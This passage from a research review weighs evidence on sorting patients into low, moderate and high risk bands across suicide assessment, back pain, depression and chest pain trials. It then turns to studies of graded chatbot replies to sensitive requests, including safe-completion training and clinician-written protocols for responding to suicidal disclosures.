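| Hospital ward | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The clinicians ranked patients fairly well in outpatient clinics but only a little better than chance in emergency departments, where attempts were 20 times as common. One possible reason is that most people whom emergency staff assess for suicide risk are already in crisis, which makes them harder to tell apart. Emergency staff may also have prevented attempts by admitting the patients who worried them most.

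The model was more accurate in every setting even though it used only what the clinicians had recorded. The clinicians seem to have collected useful information but not fully used it in their overall rating. Part of the model's advantage may come from its finer scale, because a four-level rating produces many ties and the area under the curve counts each tie as half right.

Although the model ranked risk better, a suicide attempt was still unlikely among the people it flagged. In the figures that Spittal and colleagues extracted from this study, the model flagged 70% of the cases in which an attempt followed within 180 days, but only 2.2% of all the cases it flagged were followed by an attempt in that time.

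Because base rates differ, a "moderate" rating in an emergency department may imply a much higher chance of an attempt than the same rating in an outpatient clinic.

### Does the middle band predict worse?

A "moderate" rating doesn't predict whether a patient will die, so it makes little sense to count it as right or wrong. A fairer test is whether patients in the middle band have an outcome rate between those of the low and high bands. The pooled studies can't be used for this test because Large and colleagues compared one high-risk group with everyone else.

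The best data come from the US Veterans Health Administration, which screens patients once a year with the Columbia questions. Patients who have recently thought about how they would attempt suicide, or who have shown suicidal behaviour in the past three months, get a fuller evaluation. The clinician records suicidal thoughts and behaviour, warning signs, long-standing risk factors and protective factors such as social support, then uses their own judgement to assign the acute and chronic ratings described in the previous section.

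*Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration* (Saulnier, Bagge and colleagues, 2025) followed up 269,374 of these evaluations. The table compares the suicide rates after each rating with the results for the two English scales that have a middle band.

| Rating and outcome | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans, acute risk: suicide within a year | 0.21% | 0.44% | 0.58% |
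| Veterans, chronic risk: suicide within a year | 0.16% | 0.37% | 0.62% |
| SAD PERSONS: suicide within six months | 0.43% | 0.45% | 0.68% |
| Modified SAD PERSONS: suicide within six months | 0.42% | 0.81% | 0% |
| SAD PERSONS: repeat self-harm within six months | 27.8% | 28.1% | 34.0% |
| Modified SAD PERSONS: repeat self-harm within six months | 28.5% | 26.4% | 31.8% |

Among veterans, the suicide risk of the intermediate band fell between those of the low and high bands, as it should. An intermediate acute rating was associated with about twice the risk of suicide within a year as a low one, and the confidence interval (1.73 to 2.49 times) leaves little doubt that the two bands differed. The acute scale separated intermediate from high risk less clearly. These rates count evaluations, not people, so a veteran who had several evaluations in the year before their death appears more than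 once.

On the SAD PERSONS Scale, people rated moderate were no more likely to self-harm again than people rated low. The scale was weak overall, not only in the middle band. People rated high were only about six percentage points more likely to self-harm again than those rated moderate, and the scale's predictions were barely better than chance. On the modified scale, suicide was more common in the middle band than in the high band, but that difference rests on three suicides in the middle band and none in the high band.

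Suicide scales therefore predict poorly in the high and low bands as well as the middle. Fewer than 1% of the high acute ratings given to veterans were followed by a suicide within a year. Half of the evaluations that preceded a suicide within a year rated acute risk as low, and 133 of the 385 veterans who died had at least one evaluation in the previous year that rated both acute and chronic risk as low. *Suicide prediction, prevention, and the blame culture* (Beezhold, Porter and colleagues, 2025) describes a Danish study of psychiatric inpatients in which only 12% of suicides occurred among high-risk patients.

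Good care for high-risk patients can't explain all of this. Even if that care had prevented half of the suicides that would have followed a high acute rating, only about 1.2% of those ratings would have been followed by a suicide within the year without it.

Acute ratings in the veterans' scheme also weren't clearly better than chronic ratings at predicting suicide over the next few weeks, although they should be. In the first 30 days, the risk of suicide was 3.2 times as high after a high acute rating as after a low one, and 3.8 times as high after a high chronic rating as after a low one. Only 144 evaluations preceded a suicide in that period, so the difference between the two ratios could be due to chance. Still, the results provide no evidence that clinicians could distinguish patients in immediate danger from those at long-term risk.

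Saulnier and colleagues found that neither rating was significantly associated with suicide within 30 days after they adjusted for everything else in the evaluation. This is a demanding test because they adjusted for the suicidal thoughts and preparations on which clinicians presumably based their ratings. The result suggests that the ratings add little to the information behind them. Several other items in the evaluation did predict suicide within 30 days, including suicidal thoughts, direct preparations and ready access to a highly lethal means. None of the 14 protective factors did, so a clinician who lowers a rating because a patient has a supportive family or hope for the future may be making a mistake.

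In the agreement studies, clinicians agreed less about middle cases than about extreme ones, but in the follow-up studies, the outcomes of patients in the middle band were no less predictable than those of other patients. A hospital could train its staff to agree much more closely on who is at moderate risk and still be unable to predict which of those patients will die by suicide.

### What English guidance asks for instead

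The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidelines in England, has acted on evidence of this kind. Its guideline on self-harm, as quoted by Beezhold and colleagues, tells clinicians not to use scales, or an overall rating of low, medium or high risk, to predict suicide or repeat self-harm, or to decide who should be offered treatment or discharged. This applies to high and low ratings as well as medium ones.

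According to Taylor and colleagues, NICE guidance still calls for a mental health specialist to consider the risk of further harm, as part of a psychosocial assessment after every episode of self-harm, and to plan follow-up around the person's needs. *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* adds that the treatment plan should still contain a "risk formulation", a written account of the patient's history, strengths, limitations and current state. Unlike the word "moderate", a formulation can suggest a way to help, for example by recording that someone is most at risk after arguments with a partner.

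Spittal and colleagues recommend something similar for everyone a hospital treats for self-harm, whatever their risk rating. Staff should assess and respond to each person's needs, treat the risk factors that can change, and provide aftercare that has been shown to work.

Beezhold and colleagues give another reason not to rely on prediction. Many people who attempt suicide act within minutes of deciding to, so a clinician who saw such a person a week earlier could not have discovered a decision the person hadn't yet made. They also argue that investigations after a suicide often assume better care would have prevented it, which is hard to defend when so many deaths follow a low risk rating.

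The English approach is hard to put into practice. Only 55% of the visits that Steeg and colleagues studied led to a psychosocial assessment, so assessing everyone would require many more staff. *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* also points out that a risk formulation draws on much the same factors as the old scales. This overlap may be one reason clinicians still carry out the kind of risk assessment that the guideline discourages.

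### The case for keeping bands

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) defend risk prediction but not risk bands. In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, they argue that a model should estimate each person's probability of suicide instead of labelling them low-risk or high-risk. They also object to judging models mainly by positive predictive value, because the right threshold for acting depends on the clinical context. By their argument, a weak prediction can justify some decisions but not others. A 2% chance of suicide within a year may be a good reason to telephone someone next week, but it is a poor reason to detain them in hospital.

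Bands can also help clinics organise work. When a clinic has only one free appointment today, a written scheme makes its reasons for choosing a patient easier to check. The Veterans Health Administration's ratings provide some basis for such choices, because suicide became more common with each step up the combined acute and chronic ratings. Steeg and colleagues accept that scales may remind less experienced staff what to ask about, as long as nobody uses the score alone to predict suicide or allocate treatment.

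US guidance on suicide screening is divided. Spittal and colleagues note that the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, recommends asking everyone over 12 in behavioural health services about suicidal thoughts, but the US Preventive Services Task Force does not recommend that primary care doctors screen for suicide risk. In *Suicide risk assessment*, Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) conclude that neither clinical judgement nor artificial intelligence predicts suicidal behaviour accurately enough. They set out three alternative approaches to assessment and combine them in a model for clinicians.

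Large and colleagues trace the disagreement to whether there is some form of care that high-risk patients should get and low-risk patients should not. Without such care, even accurate bands would be pointless. Safety plans and follow-up calls are cheap and safe, so there is little reason to ration them by band. Admission to a psychiatric ward is expensive and can be distressing, so clinicians need some way to decide who should have it. Trials are needed to show whether sorting patients saves lives. In *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial*, Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues (2025) describe a trial that will test a risk identification model in clinics at three American health systems. They note that few earlier studies have measured the effect of such models on suicide attempts.

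The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. Supportive engagement and a crisis number have little downside, so a low risk rating is a bad reason to withhold them from someone who discloses suicidal thoughts. Alerting a relative or the emergency services is more serious and needs stronger grounds, which can come from what the person is saying now. Someone who says they are about to act needs an urgent response, even if their estimated chance of suicide over the following year is low.

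## Clinical trials of care matched to risk

To find out whether matching care to patients' risk bands helps them, researchers need a trial in which some patients get matched care and similar patients get ordinary care.

Trials of care matched to risk are hard to run for suicide because deaths are rare. Among the American veterans described in the previous section, 0.44% of intermediate acute ratings were followed by suicide within a year. If care halved that rate, a trial would need about 10,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The best evidence on treating three risk bands differently therefore comes from back pain, where lasting disability is common enough for a trial of a few hundred patients to be informative.

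### Low, medium and high risk in back pain

*Comparison of stratified primary care management for low back pain* (Hill, Whitehurst and colleagues, 2011) reports the STarT Back trial, which tested a short questionnaire that sorts patients by their risk of lasting disability. The trial randomly assigned 851 adults from ten English general practices, two-thirds of them to care matched to their risk. Every patient had a 30-minute assessment and advice session with a physiotherapist.

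In the matched group, the patient's band then determined their treatment. Low-risk patients got no further treatment, medium-risk patients got a course of physiotherapy, and high-risk patients got physiotherapy that also dealt with psychological and social obstacles to recovery. In the comparison group, physiotherapists didn't know the patient's band and used their own judgement.

After a year, disability had fallen by 4.3 points on a 24-point scale with matched care and by 3.3 points without it. The adjusted difference was 1.06 points (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 1.86). Matched care cost £240 per patient, slightly less than the £274 without it. The table gives the results by band, with the extra improvement from matched care in points.

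| Band | Referred for physiotherapy, own judgement | Referred, matched care | Extra improvement at 4 months | Extra improvement at 12 months (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49% | 7% | 0.66 | 0.12 (−1.13 to 1.38) |
| Medium | 60% | 98% | 1.99 | 1.33 (0.15 to 2.52) |
| High | 65% | 100% | 2.53 | 1.22 (−0.47 to 2.91) |

Without the questionnaire, physiotherapists referred about half of the low-risk patients and only about two-thirds of the high-risk ones. Matched care spared most low-risk patients a course of treatment, with no sign that they did worse. Only intermediate-risk patients had a statistically clear gain at one year, but the estimated gain for high-risk patients was nearly the same and came from fewer patients, so the trial doesn't show that matching works better for intermediate-risk patients than for high-risk ones.

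The trial also doesn't show that sorting patients by risk caused the gain. Physiotherapists who treated medium-risk patients in the matched group had three days of extra training, and those who treated high-risk patients had nine. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of better referrals from that of better physiotherapy.

A rough calculation suggests that both mattered. Matched care sent 39 more of every 100 medium-risk patients to physiotherapy. If those extra referrals alone produced the average gain of 1.33 points, each would have had to reduce disability by about 3.4 points. That is almost as much as the total improvement among medium-risk patients in the comparison group (3.6 points), which seems a lot to expect from a referral.

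### Later trials of the same approach

Rhon, Greenlee and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Risk-Stratified Care on Disability Among Adults With Low Back Pain*, count five large randomised trials of this approach to back pain, including their own. Only the original trial found an advantage over usual care.

The American TARGET trial tested matched care only in high-risk patients. Delitto, Patterson and Stevans (2021), in *Stratified care to prevent chronic low back pain in high-risk patients*, report that 47% of high-risk patients at clinics using the scheme had chronic pain after six months, compared with 51% at other clinics. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers had this outcome for only 1,293 of 2,300 patients.

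Doctors at the clinics using the scheme referred only 36% of their high-risk patients for the matched therapy. If the therapy helped only the patients who were referred, a difference of four percentage points overall would mean a difference of about 11 points among them. The results are equally compatible with no effect. The trial's funder, PCORI, adds that the researchers did not measure whether physiotherapists delivered the therapy as intended.

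The questionnaire predicted chronic pain well in TARGET. According to PCORI, 20% of low-risk, 33% of medium-risk and 50% of high-risk patients developed it, a clearer separation than suicide scales usually achieve across three risk groups. Yet the high-risk patients gained little or nothing from care matched to their risk.

Rhon and colleagues avoided TARGET's referral problem by automating referrals at two US military hospitals. They randomly assigned 290 patients, and after a year the average disability scores were almost identical, at 5.14 with matched care and 5.16 with usual care. In the middle risk band, the scores were 5.7 and 6.7 respectively, a gap similar to the one in STarT Back. But that band had only 120 patients, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

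Other features of the military trial may have hidden a benefit. About 61% of the usual-care patients received physiotherapy anyway. In the matched group, medium- and high-risk patients made similar numbers of physiotherapy visits, so by that measure the three risk bands received only two levels of care. The patients were also much younger than those in STarT Back, and only 7% were high-risk.

The original trial's team later tested a similar scheme for five kinds of pain, including knee and shoulder pain (Hill, Garvin and colleagues, 2022, *Risk-based stratified primary care for common musculoskeletal pain presentations (STarT MSK)*). Average pain over six months was 4.4 out of 10 in practices that used the scheme and 4.6 in those that didn't, which was not a significant difference.

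Doctors completed the risk questionnaire in only 30% of the consultations where they could have. The computer prompt often appeared after the patient had left the room, and many doctors said they had no time. Low use would greatly limit the scheme's reach, but it doesn't explain why the patients who took part gained so little. The researchers recruited them from consultations in which doctors had completed the questionnaire, and doctors reported choosing a matched treatment in 77% of those. The researchers nevertheless suggest low use as one reason for the disappointing result.

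The scheme also led doctors to prescribe more short courses of strong opioids, which was unwanted. The researchers link this to their decision, after a pilot study, to add weak opioids to the treatment options for medium-risk patients. If they are right, a poorly chosen option for this group made care worse.

The recent *Multidisciplinary expert consensus on clinical diagnosis and therapies for low back pain* gives matched care only a weak recommendation, which reflects these mixed results.

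### Depression: matching or simply more treatment?

Depression services in England normally use stepped care. Most patients start with a brief treatment, such as guided self-help, and move to longer therapy if they are still unwell. Stepped care needs little prediction at the start because the service can correct an early mistake.

*Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues, 2021) compared stepped care with a scheme that predicts which patients will do badly. The trial randomly assigned 30 clinicians, who assessed 951 patients. For half of the clinicians, a computer program estimated each patient's chance of recovery and recommended either brief or intensive treatment, with no middle band. It classed 24% of all patients as "complex" and recommended intensive therapy for them from the start.

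Among patients who began with clinically significant depression, 52.3% recovered with the matching scheme and 45.1% with stepped care. Among the less complex "standard" cases, the rates were 58.3% and 48.3%. Among the complex cases, which the researchers had expected to benefit most, they were 39.4% and 33.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. There were only 225 complex cases, so the trial can't establish that the scheme helped one group more than the other.

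About 57% of patients in the matching scheme received intensive therapy, compared with 29% under stepped care, and the scheme cost about £105 more per patient. At least 126 standard cases started with intensive therapy because the program also recommended it for conditions such as post-traumatic stress disorder. Delgadillo and colleagues accept that the extra therapy, rather than the matching, may explain the better results.

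Clinicians followed the scheme for 90% of patients, far more often than doctors did in TARGET, so poor adherence was not the problem. To isolate the effect of matching, a trial would have to give both groups the same amount of intensive therapy and vary only which patients received it.

### Chest pain: testing again

In the back pain trials, patients in the middle band got a treatment. For chest pain, emergency departments instead respond to the middle band by waiting and testing again. Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood, and doctors measure it when the patient arrives and again an hour later. *Effectiveness of rapid rule-out strategy for acute coronary syndrome* notes that European and American guidelines recommend this approach.

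*An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm* gives the rules for one common version of the test:

- **Rule out** a heart attack if the first level is below 12 nanograms per litre and changes by less than 3 in the next hour. A first level below 5 is enough by itself if the pain began more than three hours before arrival.
- **Rule in** a heart attack if the level is 52 or more, or changes by 5 or more in an hour.
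- **Observe** everyone else.

Patients in the observe group have another test at three hours, according to *The feasibility of the 1-h high-sensitivity cardiac troponin T algorithm* (Ruangsomboon, Mekavuthikul and colleagues, 2018). The two cut-offs let doctors be strict about both sending people home and diagnosing a heart attack, but they leave a sizeable group in between. *High-sensitivity cardiac troponin and the early rule out of myocardial infarction* reports that the observe group made up between 22% and 37% of patients in different studies. In *Comprehensive validation of early diagnostic algorithms for myocardial infarction*, the group made up 40% of 407 patients.

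Among the same 407 patients, the first test classified 13.5%, and a second test an hour later classified another 46.5%, or about 54% of those still unclassified. A version of the protocol with a two-hour wait still left about 37% in the observe group, the middle risk band.

The proportion of patients in the observe group who are having a heart attack varies by study and test. In *Identification of patients with suspected NSTE-ACS in the observe zone*, it was 7.2% of 961 patients. Figures in *The Evolution of Accelerated Diagnostic Protocols for Suspected Myocardial Infarction* imply about 14% for one type of troponin test and 7% for another. In the larger of those two samples, a heart attack was the final diagnosis for about 75% of the patients ruled in and 0.2% of those ruled out. The observe group was therefore a real intermediate group, much more clearly than the "moderate" band on the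 SAD PERSONS Scale.

Patients in the observe group are still at risk. Over the following year, 8.1% of them died or had a serious heart problem, close to the 10% in the rule-in group. Doctors admitted about half of the 961 patients to hospital. *Development and Internal Validation of a Practical Model to Identify Observe Patients* describes decisions about this group as still difficult and often dependent on further tests.

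*Health Care Resource Utilization for Patients With Suspected Myocardial Infarction* covers 32,608 patients in a randomised trial where American emergency departments switched from a three-hour protocol to the one-hour protocol. The change reduced heart tests and time in the department but did not change how many patients went home. The trial compared two testing schedules and did not test either against having no observe group.

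A test can be accurate and still may not lead to care that changes a patient's outcome. The British Heart Foundation's *Study finds no benefit of heart CT scan* describes a trial with 3,170 people whose doctors had already ruled out a heart attack. According to the trial's protocol, these patients had intermediate troponin levels, which put them at higher risk of future heart trouble. Adding a CT scan of the heart's arteries did not reduce heart attacks or cardiac deaths over three years.

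### Safety planning after a suicidal crisis

Some suicide prevention care doesn't depend on predicting risk. In safety planning, a trained clinician helps someone write down the signs that a crisis is coming, ways to cope, people to contact and steps to make their surroundings safer. Clinicians usually offer it to people who have suicidal thoughts or have harmed themselves, whatever their risk score. This fits the NICE advice against using risk bands to decide who gets treatment.

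In the best-known study, Stanley and colleagues (2018) combined a safety plan with follow-up phone calls for veterans leaving emergency departments. *Addressing Suicide in the Veteran Population* reports 45% fewer suicidal behaviours over the next six months. Patients were also more than twice as likely to engage with mental health services, according to *Exploring the experiences of mental health professionals*.

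The study was a cohort comparison, although *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* describes it as a randomised trial. Patients were not randomly assigned to receive the plan and calls, so those who did, or the hospitals that treated them, may have differed from the others in ways that affected the results. Because the patients received both together, it is also impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the calls.

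A later trial randomised the timing or delivery of a programme across eight emergency departments. The programme increased safety planning and suicide screening for all adults, and was followed by 43% fewer suicides and suicide-related health visits. This is better evidence that a hospital can reduce suicidal crises, but it doesn't separate the effect of safety planning from that of screening. In the same review, adults who had safety planning showed 43% less suicidal behaviour (pooled relative risk 0.57, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.80).

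Evidence for young people is more limited. In a randomised trial of a crisis intervention that involved families and included a safety plan, 92% of young patients received follow-up care, compared with 76% after usual care. This increase is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the intervention reduced suicide attempts.

*Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations* concludes that safety planning appears to work better alongside calls, referrals or other continuing support than alone. In *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention*, a randomised trial, a clinician wrote the plan with each person in jail and then aimed to telephone them at least four times over the six months after release.

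The American veterans' health service has adopted the combination for people who are at risk of suicide but safe enough to go home. Clinicians still have to decide whom to admit, so safety planning works as a middle response between ordinary discharge and admission. But they don't have to divide the people going home into low and medium risk before offering safety planning.

### When matching could help, and what a chatbot can do

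The back pain trials show why risk bands need to differ in what helps patients, as well as in their outlook. Low-risk patients did about as well without further physiotherapy, so identifying them reduced the amount of treatment given. TARGET's high-risk patients had a much worse outlook, but the scheme had no better care that clearly reached and helped them.

A chatbot can sometimes distinguish people's needs from one message, such as when one person discloses suicidal thoughts and another asks about a method. It can respond to them differently without predicting what either will do. But none of these trials tested sorting by the content of a message, so they don't establish that it improves outcomes.

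The middle response must also be useful, which in the theory section's terms means beating a random mixture of the responses on either side. A chatbot's clarifying question is only a little like a second troponin test. The test has known error rates and a patient can't misreport the result, whereas a user can give a false answer or stop replying. A hospital can also watch the patient during the wait. In a single exchange, a chatbot can't use the answer to its question.

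Similarly, one chatbot reply can suggest making a safety plan, and perhaps help someone begin it, but it can't supply a trained clinician or a call the following week. The 43% and 45% reductions are therefore weak evidence of what a chatbot would achieve by listing some coping strategies and a crisis number.

People or software also have to follow the scheme. A chatbot doesn't run short of time as a family doctor does, and it can assess a message before the user leaves. But ChatGPT Health often failed to display its crisis notice, so developers can't assume that an automated rule will always work. Automated referral also did not make the matched care more effective in the military back pain trial.

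Stepped care may be a more useful model for longer conversations. A chatbot could start with a supportive reply to anyone who discloses distress, then change its response if the person describes a plan or says they are about to act. It would need to detect when the situation changed, but it would not need to judge everyone's risk correctly from the first message.

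## Experiments comparing graded responses with refusing or complying

Researchers have directly compared response policies for language models, but they have measured the replies, not what happened to users afterward. The largest comparison comes from OpenAI, which trained GPT-5 to give limited help when a full answer would be unsafe.

### Safe-completion training

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) begins with two prompts asking for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. One read like an engineering exercise, and the other was slightly blunter. OpenAI's o3 model, trained to either comply or refuse, answered the first in full and refused the second outright. The details would have been equally dangerous in either reply, so the difference in responses came from the wording.

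GPT-5 received the first prompt too. It withheld the figures, pointed to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier. OpenAI had trained it to choose among three kinds of reply:

- **Direct answer:** the model answers in full because the request is harmless.
- **Safe completion:** the model gives general guidance without operational detail because the policy restricts the subject but doesn't forbid it.
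- **Refusal with redirection:** the model declines, briefly explains why and offers alternatives because even partial help would be unsafe.

The training has two stages. In the first, an existing reasoning model receives each prompt with the relevant safety policy and writes out its reasoning and an answer. The new model learns to imitate both without seeing the policy, so it has to learn what the policy requires. The second stage is reinforcement learning. One grader scores each reply for safety (s) and another for helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1, and the reward is h × s.

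Suppose the policy allows general guidance on a question but no operational detail. The scores below are invented to show how the reward works.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General guidance plus one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| General guidance only | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with a reason and alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
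| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

General guidance gets the highest reward. A reward that only checks whether the model correctly complied or refused would not train the model to give this reply. But multiplying helpfulness by safety can still favor some breaches of the policy. If the grader gave the borderline reply 0.8 for safety instead of 0.6, its reward would rise to 0.64 and the model would learn to include the detail. A mild breach increases the reward whenever it raises helpfulness by a larger factor than it lowers safety.

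The reward has no term for the probability that the user means harm (p). In the notation of the theory section, the training is meant to reduce the loss from limited help for both kinds of user (a and b), and it does not change p. Intent still matters in extreme cases, since OpenAI's policy on illicit behaviour calls for a refusal when a user states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information requested is general.

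### Results on about 9,000 prompts

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had the same architecture and training, except that one had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Another model sorted the prompts by intent and graded the answers for safety (safe or unsafe) and helpfulness (1 to 4). The table shows how the safe-completion model in each pair differed from the refusal-trained one.

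| Intent | Controlled pair, safety | Controlled pair, helpfulness | Production pair, safety | Production pair, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 percentage points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 percentage points higher | Higher |

The result for dual-use prompts in the controlled pair is the most informative because the model became both safer and more helpful. Greater caution alone would have made it safer but less helpful. We would expect improvement on both measures if a third kind of response were better than any mixture of complying and refusing.

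The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts means less than it seems to, because a model can gain a point or two just by declining more constructively. The grading scale gives 1 to a flat refusal, 2 to a reply that offers safety education and 3 to one that offers useful alternatives. A refusal-trained model that had learned to explain itself and suggest alternatives might have closed much of the gap.

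Yuan and colleagues also averaged helpfulness over safe replies only, so the two models' averages come from different sets of replies. This probably understates the safe-completion model's helpfulness when it is the safer of the two. For example, a refusal-trained model might answer 60 of 100 prompts safely and in full (4 points each), refuse 20 (1 point each) and answer the other 20 unsafely. Its average over the 80 safe replies would be 3.25. If a safe-completion model gave the same 60 full answers and replied to the other 40 prompts with safety advice worth 2 points each, its average would be 3.20. It would score slightly lower even though it gave no unsafe answers and was more helpful on the 20 prompts that the first model refused.

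A human evaluation avoided the problem by showing reviewers both models' replies to the same prompt. It covered 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, and three to five reviewers judged each comparison. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy or know which model had written which reply.

| Pair | Replies rated safe, refusal training | Replies rated safe, safe-completion training | Refusal-trained reply more helpful | Safe-completion reply more helpful |
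|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| Production | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The reviewers found the safe-completion models more helpful and slightly safer, and also preferred them when asked to weigh safety and helpfulness together. These ratings are important because OpenAI's automated graders reward much the same qualities as the training did, while the reviewers had no such connection to it.

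#### Less severe failures

Safe-completion models' mistakes were also less serious. An automated grader rated the harmfulness of each reply as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how severe and how likely the harm was. The clearest figures come from 620 prompts related to biological risks. Among the unsafe replies, 42.7% of o3's were rated moderate or high, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe replies.

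The two models in the controlled pair were about equally safe on the biological prompts, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. The larger safety gain in the production pair could therefore come from GPT-5's other improvements. The controlled safe-completion model was also slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, although Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor.

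OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour as well as its training method. The old policy required models to refuse anything that resembled a request for advice on wrongdoing, while the test under the new one is whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier. If the refusal-trained model in the controlled pair was trained on the old policy, some of the difference between the two models comes from the policy rather than the reward.

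#### What this says about suicide

The test prompts fell into four categories, none of which was self-harm: illicit behaviour (67%), hate (14%), sensitive information (10%) and erotic content (9%). The severity grades also don't account for who reads the reply, and a reply that would do little harm to most people could be dangerous for someone in a suicidal crisis.

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter summary of the research, adds that both the reasoning and chat versions of GPT-5 had this training. GPT-5's results on the RAND questions are therefore some evidence about graded responses to questions about suicide. The results are consistent with a graded policy, but they can't show how often GPT-5 gave the limited help it was trained to give.

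### What users think of partial answers

Limited help has a drawback if people find it as frustrating as a refusal. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Let Them Down Easy!*, where 480 Americans rated 3,840 chatbot replies. Each participant read a question and was assigned a harmless or harmful motive for asking it. For example, a request for classic jokes might come from someone compiling a light-hearted book or someone looking for material to offend people.

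Participants rated five kinds of reply: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a refusal that offered related information, a partial answer and a full answer. They liked full answers best. Compared with a full answer, a partial answer lowered positive ratings, such as satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again, less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

Participants preferred full answers even when their assigned motive was harmful, so developers can't rely on user preference to decide which requests a model should answer, though it can help them choose among equally safe replies. The participants were also role-playing, and the researchers couldn't check whether they stayed in role. Someone who really needs an answer might be much less satisfied with general information than the participants were.

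The partial answers are also a poor model for questions about danger because Zheng and colleagues defined them as deliberately vague replies that seem cooperative and never mention that anything is missing. A parent who asks how dangerous something in a cupboard is could take such a reply for a complete answer and fail to act. GPT-5's reply about fireworks, by contrast, stated what it was withholding. The study didn't test whether people would like partial answers as much if the chatbot told them the answers were partial.

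Language models seldom give partial answers without special training. Zheng and colleagues classified replies from nine models and found partial answers less often than other kinds of refusal. They also tested six models that score replies, including reward models like those developers use in reinforcement learning. The scoring models often ranked partial answers lowest among the kinds of refusal, so training with these models would discourage the kind that participants liked best.

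#### The tone of a refusal

Even when a model has to decline, its wording can do harm. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined how models phrase refusals for different kinds of harmful request. Refusals about suicide and self-harm were more compassionate than others, but about 40% still took a negative stance towards the user or the request. NICE clinical guidance calls for a non-judgmental attitude. A person who asks about a method and receives a moral rebuke doesn't get the information, but may also be less willing to say more.

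Developers can train a model's tone separately from its decision to refuse. *PsychoSafe* provides 8,019 pairs of prompts and refusals that acknowledge how the person feels and redirect them constructively. Language models judged the trained models' responses to 500 new prompts, and two people checked those judgments. This kind of training improves the refusals at one end of a graded policy, but it does not determine which requests the model should refuse.

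### Training models to reply constructively

*Oyster-I* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a model trained for people who ask risky questions without meaning harm, including people in distress and people who hold false beliefs. The model learns to consider the user's needs, the possible risks and the relevant safety rules, and then plan its reply, before it answers.

The team tested it on 383 queries at three levels: 101 with no risk, 182 that were well-intentioned but potentially harmful, and 100 deliberate attacks. The top level reflects the user's hostility rather than how much danger a person is in, so someone about to attempt suicide would have no obvious place on this scale.

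Human raters judged whether each reply was safe, then rated how willing they would be to return if they were the user. A "constructive score" combines the two ratings: a safe reply scores higher if the user would return, and an unsafe one can score as low as −1. The score penalizes an appealing but unsafe reply more heavily than OpenAI's reward, which gives it 0. The table shows the human ratings.

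| Model | Safety | Willingness to return | Constructive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before the training | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Oyster-I, after the training | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| o1 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The training raised Oyster-I's constructive score by making its replies safer. Raters were slightly less willing to return to it than to the original model, so these figures aren't evidence that it became more helpful. Still, the results show that a model can be very safe without deterring people as much as o1 did.

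A second experiment comes closer to comparing constructive training with ordinary safety training. The team applied its method to a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and compared the result with RealSafe, another safety-trained version of the same model. A language model judge gave the team's version a constructive score of 0.55 and RealSafe 0.33. The two versions had different training data, so the constructive approach may not account for the whole difference.

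Willingness to return is also a doubtful goal when the user is in crisis. In one published example about suicide, a flat refusal scored 0, a sympathetic refusal with a crisis line scored 0.67, and a longer reply that also corrected a false belief scored 1. That order seems reasonable, but a reply that led someone to call a friend instead of returning to the chatbot could be better than all three.

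### A clinician-written protocol for disclosures

Goel and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence on suicide because they tested replies to disclosures, where refusal can do harm. They used 1,504 posts from r/SuicideWatch, 1,500 social media posts from a self-harm detection dataset, and 243 posts about self-harm from X. Eight models replied to each post under four conditions: with no added information, with labels describing the post, with a response protocol, and with both the labels and the protocol.

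The labels on the Reddit posts were themes such as loneliness, self-hate or feeling like a burden. The labels in the other two sets marked posts as being about self-harm. None of the labels was a clinical rating of the person's risk.

Clinicians helped write the protocol, which has three levels of concern. At the crisis level, the model should focus on immediate safety, crisis services and trusted people. At the elevated level, it should validate the person's feelings, ask directly about safety and encourage them to seek support. At the standard level, it should engage with empathy and avoid unnecessary talk of emergencies. The protocol also specifies how to structure a reply and prohibits diagnosis and treatment.

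#### Labels and the protocol had different effects

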